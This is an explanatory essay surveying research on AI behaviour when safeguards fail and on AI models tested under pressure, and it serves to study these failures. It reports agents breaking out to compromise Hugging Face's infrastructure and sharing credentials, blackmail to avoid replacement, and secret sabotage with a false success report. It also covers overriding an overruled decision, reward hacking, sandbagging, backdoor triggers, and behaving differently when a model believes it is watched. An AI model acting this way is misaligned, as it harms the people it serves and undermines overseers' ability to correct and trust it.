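In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while attempting ExploitGym, a difficult hacking benchmark. OpenAI then built an evaluation to measure how readily a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure while it works on that benchmark. Researchers ran the evaluation with and without ChatGPT's system prompt and harness (scaffold). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that having both in place could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

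The July agents had run without this production setup, so a test of the finished product could have been accurate about ChatGPT and still have badly underestimated the danger inside the company. Suppose a developer had run many trials with the production setup, seen no compromises, and concluded that the rate of compromise was below 0.1 per cent. If the setup reduces the rate by a factor of 100, the rate without it could still be as high as 10 per cent. Conversely, a developer who tested only the bare model would greatly overestimate the rate for ChatGPT.

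Testers can only find the factor by testing both setups, and it may not be the same for a different task or for the next model, so they can't rely on measuring it once and using it to convert later results. In its post, OpenAI gives the ratio without the rates behind it, which matter because a fall from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent would still leave a serious problem. OpenAI also says that the tendency "can" drop this much, which may describe a favourable comparison.

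It is also unclear why the rate fell. The system prompt may have made the model more cautious, or the harness may have offered fewer ways into the infrastructure. If the harness was the cause, the model's tendencies might not have changed, and the rate would rise again when more ways in were available. Testing the prompt and the harness separately would help show which explanation is right.

OpenAI also tested other production safeguards by applying them to records of the incident. Its auto-review system, which checks an agent's actions, flagged many of the dangerous ones. The company says that its monitor of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That claim is about the monitor in use in August, after the company had begun to learn from the incident. Replaying a record can show that a monitor would have raised an alarm, but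 not how the agents would have reacted to being blocked or whether staff would have responded in time.

### Capability without any safeguards

Developers of a model that anyone can download have to assume that somebody will remove every safeguard and train the model further. OpenAI simulated this in 2025, before it published the parameters of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at the company call this malicious fine-tuning. They acted as a well-equipped attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity.

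Even then, the model performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that could not be downloaded and that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other downloadable models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The study comes much closer to measuring harm after safeguards fail than an ordinary capability test does, because the testers trained the model for the harmful task instead of only prompting it. Its conclusion still depends on how strong their attack was. Outsiders may have better training data or find better methods, and they can keep trying for years because released parameters cannot be recalled. The result also depends on how much computing power the model has during use, since AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits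 on it changes the measured capability of agents. Because the study compares gpt-oss with o3, it is reassuring only if the company's judgement of o3 was right.

Developers can try to make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective in downloadable protein models, but that the protection did not necessarily survive further training. A developer who tested only the filtered model could therefore underestimate what it could do after someone else trained it further.

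AISI's most recent test without safeguards, reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), measured hacking skill directly. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness, and an agent had to gain administrative control of the part used for research. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

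Twelve successes out of 12 would be very unlikely if the model's true success rate were below about 78 per cent, so this result is strong evidence about that network. It is less certain how well the result applies to real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of AISI's caveats: the network was small, it had no cloud services, no security staff or AI defenders responded to the attack, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections. These conditions could have made the task easier than a real attack, but a better harness, a larger budget or help from a person might have made the models more capable.

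The testers set the harmful goal in both OpenAI's study and AISI's network test, so neither gives the probability that a model would use these skills unprompted.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can also change a model's behaviour in ways the trainer never intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

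The misaligned answers almost disappeared when the researchers altered the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone did not explain the change. One interpretation is that the model learned something general about what sort of assistant it was, not just how to write bad code.

The insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often than a model trained to comply with them, yet it gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A test that measured only refusals would have ranked the insecure-code model as safer.

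In another version of the experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers around 50 per cent of the time with the trigger and less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it. This resembles the worst case in Srivastava's theorem, in which a model looks safe until some rare condition holds, but here it happened in a real language model. The researchers planted the trigger deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often such conditions arise by accident.

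*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The paper reproduced the effect in three families of models, including some very small ones, by training on narrow sets of harmful examples such as bad medical advice. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with about 6 per cent for an earlier open model trained on insecure code. Researchers can now expect this kind of change after narrow harmful training, though the rate varies greatly with the model and the data.

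Later work suggests that the details are partly predictable too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but affects answers to some questions much more than others. They recorded the model's internal activations on each test question before the narrow training, and could use them to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A developer might one day use such measurements to find the areas where a model is most likely to change. However, the prediction method has to learn from an example of the change, and no example exists for a kind of retraining that nobody has tried.

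All these experiments scored answers to questions, and a model that writes hostile answers may not take hostile actions as an agent. Still, the results suggest that training away a model's refusals in order to test it without safeguards may change its other tendencies. The developer's earlier propensity tests may also no longer apply to a downloaded model once someone else retrains it for a narrow purpose.

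### The failures that testers choose

Testers have to choose which safeguards to remove. Five safeguards that can each be on or off make 32 combinations. A developer who tests the complete system, and then tests it with only one safeguard switched off at a time, covers six of them. The 26 combinations in which two or more safeguards are missing go untested.

Untested combinations of safeguard failures can be much worse than the tested ones. Suppose an agent attacks outside targets in 20 per cent of tasks when it has neither a careful system prompt nor a restricted harness, and in 0.2 per cent when it has either one alone. Tests that remove only one safeguard would find a rate of 0.2 per cent, so the missing safeguard would seem hardly to matter. If both failed, the rate would be a hundred times as high. Testing more combinations would solve this particular problem, which is practical when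 a safeguard is a program that staff can turn off, but harder when removing it means retraining the model.

Switching off a safeguard also differs from having the agent defeat it. In a test, the agent usually starts fresh, with the safeguard already gone. The agents that reached Hugging Face had first found ways around OpenAI's restrictions, and by then they were sharing credentials and techniques on an improvised message board. A test that starts with the safeguard off leaves out this history, which may affect what an agent can do next and what it is inclined to do.

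Testers also build the environment, and may make mistakes in it. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the agent disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The agent could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, a better starting position than AISI had intended. When language models simulate the environment, the results depend on what those models generate, such as whether a simulated developer accepts code from a stranger. Unrealistic responses could raise or lower the rate of completed attacks.

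AISI based its Astra scenarios on attacks that had already happened and considers past incidents a valuable guide to what to test. It adds that a full assessment would also have to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this "an urgent and open technical question".

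## Models placed under simulated pressure and crisis

An agent may also come under pressure when its safeguards fail. An agent that has left its sandbox could be short of time, in conflict with its operators, or about to lose the machine it runs on. Ordinary tests seldom include these conditions, but some researchers have simulated them to compare a model's behaviour in calm conditions with its behaviour under threats, deadlines or open conflict.

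### Restraint in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see. Nuclear alerts and posturing began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic attack at 850, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. Occasionally the simulation replaced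 a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes alerts and threats as well as strikes. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of these actions, and after 18 per cent of those at the level of tactical use or above. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

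Nine of the games had no stated deadline and twelve had one, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one appearance in six and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. The median of its highest level in a game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

GPT-5.2 still showed some restraint under the deadline. It described its strikes as limited to military targets, and it never chose all-out war. Two of its games reached that level only because the simulated accidents raised its choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

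Anyone who had watched only the open-ended games would have badly underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would escalate. Its opponents also underestimated it within single games. In one, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and on the final turn Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. In another, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, which Claude interpreted as weakening resolve, and Claude lost when GPT-5.2 escalated further than it had forecast.

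Claude was more consistent by the same measure. Its median highest level was about 850 with or without a deadline, so its open-ended games were a good guide to how far it would escalate under time pressure. But its honesty at low stakes was a poor guide to its honesty at higher stakes. When Claude chose actions below 200 on Payne's scale, 84 per cent matched what it had announced. Between 200 and 500, a range that includes some use of tactical nuclear weapons, only 27 per cent matched and 70 per cent were more aggressive than announced.

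An important weakness in the evidence about deadlines is that Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2's open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in the balance of power, while several of its deadline games concerned the survival of its regime or fear of a first strike. These differences could also explain why its behaviour changed. Payne argues that the deadline is the likelier explanation because GPT-5.2 changed in the same way across different scenarios. Running each scenario both ways would be a better test.

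The prompts may also explain some of the aggression. They described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and at least one scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. A model that then attacked may have been playing its assigned role. GPT-5.2's behaviour still shows that a model can look safely restrained under one set of conditions and escalate sharply under another. Payne recommends that safety evaluators test models with and without time pressure.

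### Pressure raised in steps

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of pressure. In each of its 979 scenarios, an agent has a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions warn the agent not to use the harmful tool and explain the consequences. The safe tool always returns an error, so the agent can keep trying, give up or use the harmful one. All the tools are simulated, so a model can choose an action that it could not carry out by itself.

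The researchers then applied six kinds of pressure at increasing intensity, including shortages of time, money and resources, a threat to the agent's survival and a chance to gain power. The tasks covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and self-proliferation, in which a system copies or deploys itself without human approval.

All four models highlighted in the paper chose the harmful tool considerably more often under high pressure than under none. Each kind of pressure had this effect, but the size of the increase differed between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score under pressure, at 79.0 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. A forecaster could therefore have predicted with some confidence that a similar model would choose the harmful tool more often under pressure, but would have had to test that model at that level of pressure to predict how often.

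The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent when the harmful tools had harmless-sounding names. In one example, the researchers renamed a tool for forcing privilege escalation as one for enabling direct access to a log. The tool's function and the warning about its consequences stayed the same. The model seems to have relied partly on alarming words to recognise danger. Dangerous commands on real computers often have dull names, so the higher score may be more relevant to an agent outside its sandbox.

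The high rates apply only to blocked tasks, which the agent cannot complete by permitted means. If one task in twenty were blocked and the agent behaved well in all other tasks, choosing the harmful tool in 79 per cent of blocked tasks would mean misbehaving in about 4 per cent of tasks overall. Safeguard failures may make blocked tasks more common, but the benchmark does not measure by how much.

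### The blackmail scenario

The best-known test of a model under threat comes from Agentic Misalignment, a study Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes the central scenario, in which the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a fictional company. The model learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The model can then threaten to reveal the affair unless the executive keeps it running.

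Models from many developers sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's 2026 account of its attempts to correct the behaviour, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the test.

That improvement is hard to interpret because Anthropic had been training its models to behave better in situations like this one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Misbehaviour on three tests, including the blackmail scenario, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

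However, training on near-copies of the test had little effect on other kinds of misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models that Anthropic had trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training. A developer relying on the blackmail test would have overestimated how safe Sonnet 4.5 was. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

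They had more success training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Although the model never faces the temptation itself, this training reduced misbehaviour on the three tests just as much with far less data, and improved results on a broader assessment. This is better evidence of a general change because the training was so different from the tests. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges that its methods cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action by itself.

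### New conflicts for newer models

A model that resists blackmail may still override its operators in another kind of conflict. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed more recent models in several new scenarios. In one, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that it believes would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader has overruled it and restricted its right to post messages, and the experiment will start that night.

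Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it concealed what it had done. In one run it planted a file of zeros where there should have been real data. The job appeared to finish normally but had no effect, and Gemini reported success. It admitted the change only after the project leader asked a series of direct questions.

| Model | Secret sabotage, out of 20 runs | Open but unauthorised intervention, out of 20 runs |
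|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

The Claude models in the table never sabotaged the experiment in secret, which is consistent with their perfect scores on the blackmail test. But Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in more than half of their runs, and told the team afterwards. Their blackmail scores did not predict this. Whether open disobedience is dangerous depends on the circumstances, but an operator who needs an agent to stop or stand aside would want to know beforehand that it might disobey.

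With 20 runs per model, Gemini's 11 cases of secret sabotage are compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74 per cent. The comparison between models is weaker still, because Lynch and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. A model with a low rate might have misbehaved more often if they had adjusted the scenario using that model instead.

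### A representation of desperation

Researchers at Anthropic have looked inside a model for something that might drive its behaviour under pressure. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations. For each emotion *e*, they took the average activation over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions:

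$$v_e=\bar a_e-\bar a.$$

After further cleaning, the result is an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with that emotion in the model. The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user claims to have taken a painkiller, raising the stated dose from safe to dangerous strengthens the "afraid" pattern and weakens the "calm" one.

In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model considered that it had only seven minutes left and decided to blackmail the executive. It returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails. To find out whether the pattern caused the behaviour or merely accompanied it, the researchers added some of it to the model's activations, a method called steering:

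$$a'=a+s\,v_e,$$

where *s* is the strength of the intervention. They used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 that blackmailed in 22 per cent of runs without steering. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72 per cent, while steering the opposite way lowered it to zero.

Desperation had a similar effect on reward hacking. The researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The "desperate" pattern strengthened with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating. The model cheated more often when the researchers steered it towards desperation and less often when they steered it towards calm.

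Other emotions had less straightforward effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also increased blackmail. This resembles the finding that fear makes people more cautious, though one resemblance is weak evidence of a wider similarity.

Steering the model towards desperation sometimes increased cheating while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss the danger. Anthropic suggests that developers could watch the emotion patterns for early signs of trouble.

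The effect also appears outside Claude. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study of Google's much smaller Gemma 3 12B, found that a contrast between "desperate" and "calm" could raise or lower how often the model blackmailed. A pattern associated with the decision to blackmail was much less useful for controlling that behaviour.

These experiments show that a change inside a model can alter its behaviour under threat, but the researchers chose the strength of the steering, so the results do not show how strongly a real emergency would activate the pattern. The released version of Sonnet 4.5 also rarely blackmails.

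### Whether human stress is a guide

Sehwag and colleagues based their benchmark on the finding that people generally avoid harmful acts unless they are under acute stress or have strong incentives. Basing a benchmark on this finding does not show that models respond to pressure as people do.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's emotion patterns are closer to knowledge about emotions than to emotions. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for some time. Claude has no body to prepare, and each step of its computation has a fixed structure, so an emotion pattern cannot narrow its attention or hurry it as fear does in a person. Claude's patterns are also more consistent than the brain activity that accompanies human emotions, which varies a good deal.

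Sofroniew and colleagues agree with part of this. They don't claim that Claude feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state in its activations. The activation patterns mostly concern the passage the model is reading or about to write, although the model can look back at earlier passages.

Human research on stress may be weak evidence about models, because the effects of stress on people may depend on biology that models lack. People under acute stress tend to consider fewer options, for example, but a model facing a seven-minute deadline may not. Models could still behave like stressed people because they learn from human writing, which contains many descriptions of what desperate people do. A model can reproduce that behaviour even if what causes it in people is absent.

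Fiction may be a better guide than psychology to how models behave under pressure. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model relies on what it learned from its original training text, treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and acts as an AI in such a story would. Two of their results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training another model on documents about good conduct and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

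Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that Anthropic has blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. A forecaster who predicts a model's behaviour using base rates from human history could therefore be much too optimistic. Most political leaders have coped with crises reasonably well, while AIs in fiction often turn on their makers when someone tries to switch them off.

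### One crisis run many times

Researchers can also put a model through the same crisis thousands of times, which is impossible with people. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in about two-thirds of runs on one prompt. Nobody could confidently predict its next run, but 1,000 runs would be enough to measure the rate to within about three percentage points.

Repetition removes only the uncertainty about that particular prompt. Suppose a model's rate of misbehaviour varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If researchers test *m* scenarios drawn at random from some larger family, with *k* runs of each, their estimate of the average rate over the family has a standard error of

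$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{u}{mk}},$$

where *u* is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. If $\sigma$ is 20 percentage points, 10,000 runs of a single scenario leave an error of about 20 points. Spreading the same 10,000 runs over 100 scenarios reduces it to about 2 points. The rate in the next scenario would still typically differ from the average by some 20 points, and a real crisis might not belong to the family at all.

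Several experiments suggest that rates vary widely between scenarios, since even small changes to one scenario can shift the rate sharply. Renaming tools nearly quadrupled o4-mini's score. In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to record whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every case the AI had refused, for example because the task involved mass surveillance. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the false label 74.4 per cent of the time when the prompt said that the truthful label would help train future models out of refusing, but only 3.3 per cent of the time when the prompt said that the false label would have that effect. The conversations and the correct answers were the same in both versions.

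Other changes in wording make little difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested whether a version of the Qwen model would blackmail more often if the prompt presented the scenario as a real deployment. The model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs without this information and in 8, 13 or 20 with it, depending on where in the prompt it appeared, which is not a clear change. But the model seldom described the scenario as a test even without this information, so the result may not apply to models that often do. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the internal signs that it recognised a test raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 per cent.

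### How contrived the scenarios are

One objection to all these experiments is that the scenarios are contrived. The blackmail scenario supplies a motive, a secret and a deadline within a few emails, and few real assistants will encounter all three at once. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation strengthens the objection, because if the model responds to the prompt as it would to a story, the test partly measures what the model predicts will happen in stories.

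The researchers accept much of this. Lynch and colleagues say they deliberately searched for failures, adjusted details to particular models, and sometimes included unrealistic instructions or tools in their simulations. They therefore offer their rates only as rough estimates. They aim to find specific kinds of failure that developers can then measure and guard against. Payne likewise calls his scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He wants to learn where their reasoning resembles human strategy and where it differs.

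Lynch and colleagues also cite a case that occurred outside testing. A volunteer maintainer of a widely used programming library rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. As in the blackmail scenario, an agent tried to coerce a person who had blocked its goal. The case shows that this kind of behaviour can occur in ordinary use, though one case is not enough to estimate how often.

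A real safeguard failure might also look contrived to the agent involved. An agent that has escaped its sandbox, found someone else's passwords and learned that its operators are trying to stop it is in a situation much like a film plot. If models behave worse when their circumstances resemble dramatic fiction, a similarly dramatic test could be more informative about such an emergency than a realistic day of office work. To check this, researchers would need to vary how dramatic a scenario is while keeping the choice the same. Lynch and colleagues propose a fixed, shared set of scenarios that favours no developer's models, which would suit this experiment.

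## Models that recognise a test

A simulated crisis helps predict how a model will act in a real one only if the model treats the two alike. Many models can tell when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and some behave differently as a result. Their test results therefore show how they act when they believe people are watching. After a safeguard failure, such as an escape from a sandbox or the loss of a monitor, a model may believe for the first time that nobody is watching.

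Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it are separate matters. A model may notice that a task is artificial and never mention it, or mention it and carry on exactly as it would have done anyway. Only a change in behaviour makes a forecast wrong, and a short formula shows by how much. Let *a* be the share of tests that the model takes to be tests, and *f* the share of real situations after a safeguard failure that it wrongly takes to be tests. Let $b_t$ be its rate of misbehaviour when it believes it is in a test, and $b_r$ its rate when it believes the situation is real. If nothing else differs between the tests and the failure, then

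$$\text{real rate} - \text{tested rate} = (a-f)\,(b_r-b_t).$$

The error disappears if the model cannot distinguish tests from real use, because *a* and *f* are then equal, or if it behaves the same way whether or not it classifies a situation as a test. Researchers have mostly measured how well models make this distinction. How much the classification changes their behaviour matters just as much but is harder to measure.

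### How well models detect tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first anecdote of a model recognising a test to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. During a retrieval task, the model speculated that somebody had inserted a passage as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention".

Needham and colleagues built the first dedicated benchmark for test recognition in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts of conversations and of agents at work from 61 sources, and asked nine leading models whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model reached 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

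Li and colleagues updated this method in 2026 with 12 models and 746 transcripts. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or a live product. The score is the share of answers that point to a test:

$$P(\text{eval})=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the answer to question *k* is "test" and 0 otherwise. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had already reported that larger open-weight models detect tests better than smaller ones.

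A model with an AUROC of 0.89 still makes many mistakes. If its scores for tests and for real use followed bell curves of the same width, it could correctly classify about 81 per cent of tests and the same share of real exchanges. With an AUROC of 0.76, it could correctly classify about 69 per cent of each.

These scores depend heavily on how researchers obtain them. Every model that Li and colleagues tried rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as especially like real use, so a benchmark that mixes transcripts from different models partly measures which model wrote them. The wording of the question matters too. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the task, but nearly always did when asked about the task's origin. It seems to have recognised the tasks as useful work taken from a benchmark, so whether it counts as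 recognising a test depends on which question researchers ask.

Models may also be recognising the format of a test more than the situation they are in. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that when the contents of tests and real chats were moved into each other's formats, the best AUROC for telling them apart fell to 0.622, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe of the models' internal states could still separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, so the models held information that they failed to use in their answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise found an internal distinction between tests and real use in all six models it studied.

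Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, but a model could hide its awareness by answering "real", and nobody has yet ruled this out.

### How often models mention it

Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning and count how often it remarks, unprompted, that it is being tested. Apollo Research saw this in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in some tests of scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported a rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run.

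The number of runs in which a model mentions a test is a lower limit on how often it recognises one, because models can notice a test without writing that down. Li and colleagues cite models that do not reason step by step and mentioned a test in under 1 per cent of runs, but whose behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware of being tested. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic likewise describes awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

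The company therefore also looks inside its models. An investigator with tools for reading internal states examines each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a second model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice the audited model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results for recent models. The figures for OpenAI's models come from Apollo's tests, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

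| Model | What the evaluators counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Mentions of a test in written reasoning, very high effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal awareness linked to a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

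The two companies' figures are not comparable because one company counted remarks and the other counted choices. The rates also come from alignment tests, many of them contrived. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra mentioned a test in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra often mentioned that it was in a test. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

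How much such awareness weakens a clean result depends on how many tests the model takes to be real. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without misbehaving. If it took half of them to be real, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.2 per cent on its rate of misbehaviour in situations it takes to be real. If it took only 30 to be real, the limit is about 10 per cent. These limits hold only if the tests it took to be real were otherwise like the rest, and they may have offered the least temptation to misbehave.

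### Changing what the model believes

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness while keeping the task the same. Apollo and OpenAI did this in a September 2025 study of training meant to stop models from misbehaving covertly. Covert misbehaviour became rarer when the researchers raised a model's awareness and more common when they lowered it. They therefore could not rule out that awareness explained part of the training's apparent success.

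Anthropic has done similar experiments by steering its models' activations. Suppressing the patterns for test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", according to the system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, but most other results changed little. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises a later Anthropic system card, describes the same pattern in Claude Mythos Preview, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Mythos Preview still misbehaved less with its test awareness suppressed than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

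Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the Opus 4.6 result in its card. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Alternatively, the model may recognise malicious requests partly by noticing that they look staged. If so, that suspicion would also protect it in real use, and suppressing it removed a working defence. The suppression may also have been incomplete, since thezvi notes that it reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced unspoken awareness.

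*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports an independent experiment on a much smaller open-weight model that found the opposite effect. The experiment steered the model while it answered 200 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench set. Steering it towards "deployment" made it safer, and steering it towards "evaluation" made it comply more often. The share of successful attacks changed by about 7.5 percentage points, or 15 requests in 200, and steering in random directions had no effect. One possible explanation is that a small model associates tests with questions it is supposed to answer, though the experiment did not establish this.

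Recognising a test makes some models behave better and others worse, and the direction may also vary between kinds of misbehaviour in the same model. Developers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that every model behaves worse in reality than in tests.

A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a honeypot task to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, took the forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

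This result comes from one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but another of peralice's observations suggests the same thing. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the honeypots in a larger benchmark, far less often than Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had flaws that the benchmark's designers had not intended as bait. Judging Fable 5.2 by the honeypots would have led evaluators to underestimate its tendency to exploit such flaws.

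### Underperforming on purpose

A model that recognises a capability test can hide what it is able to do. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals that Apollo Research wrote into the system prompt strongly influenced how deceptive the model was, so the result shows that GPT-5 could reason its way to sandbagging but doesn't show that it usually would.

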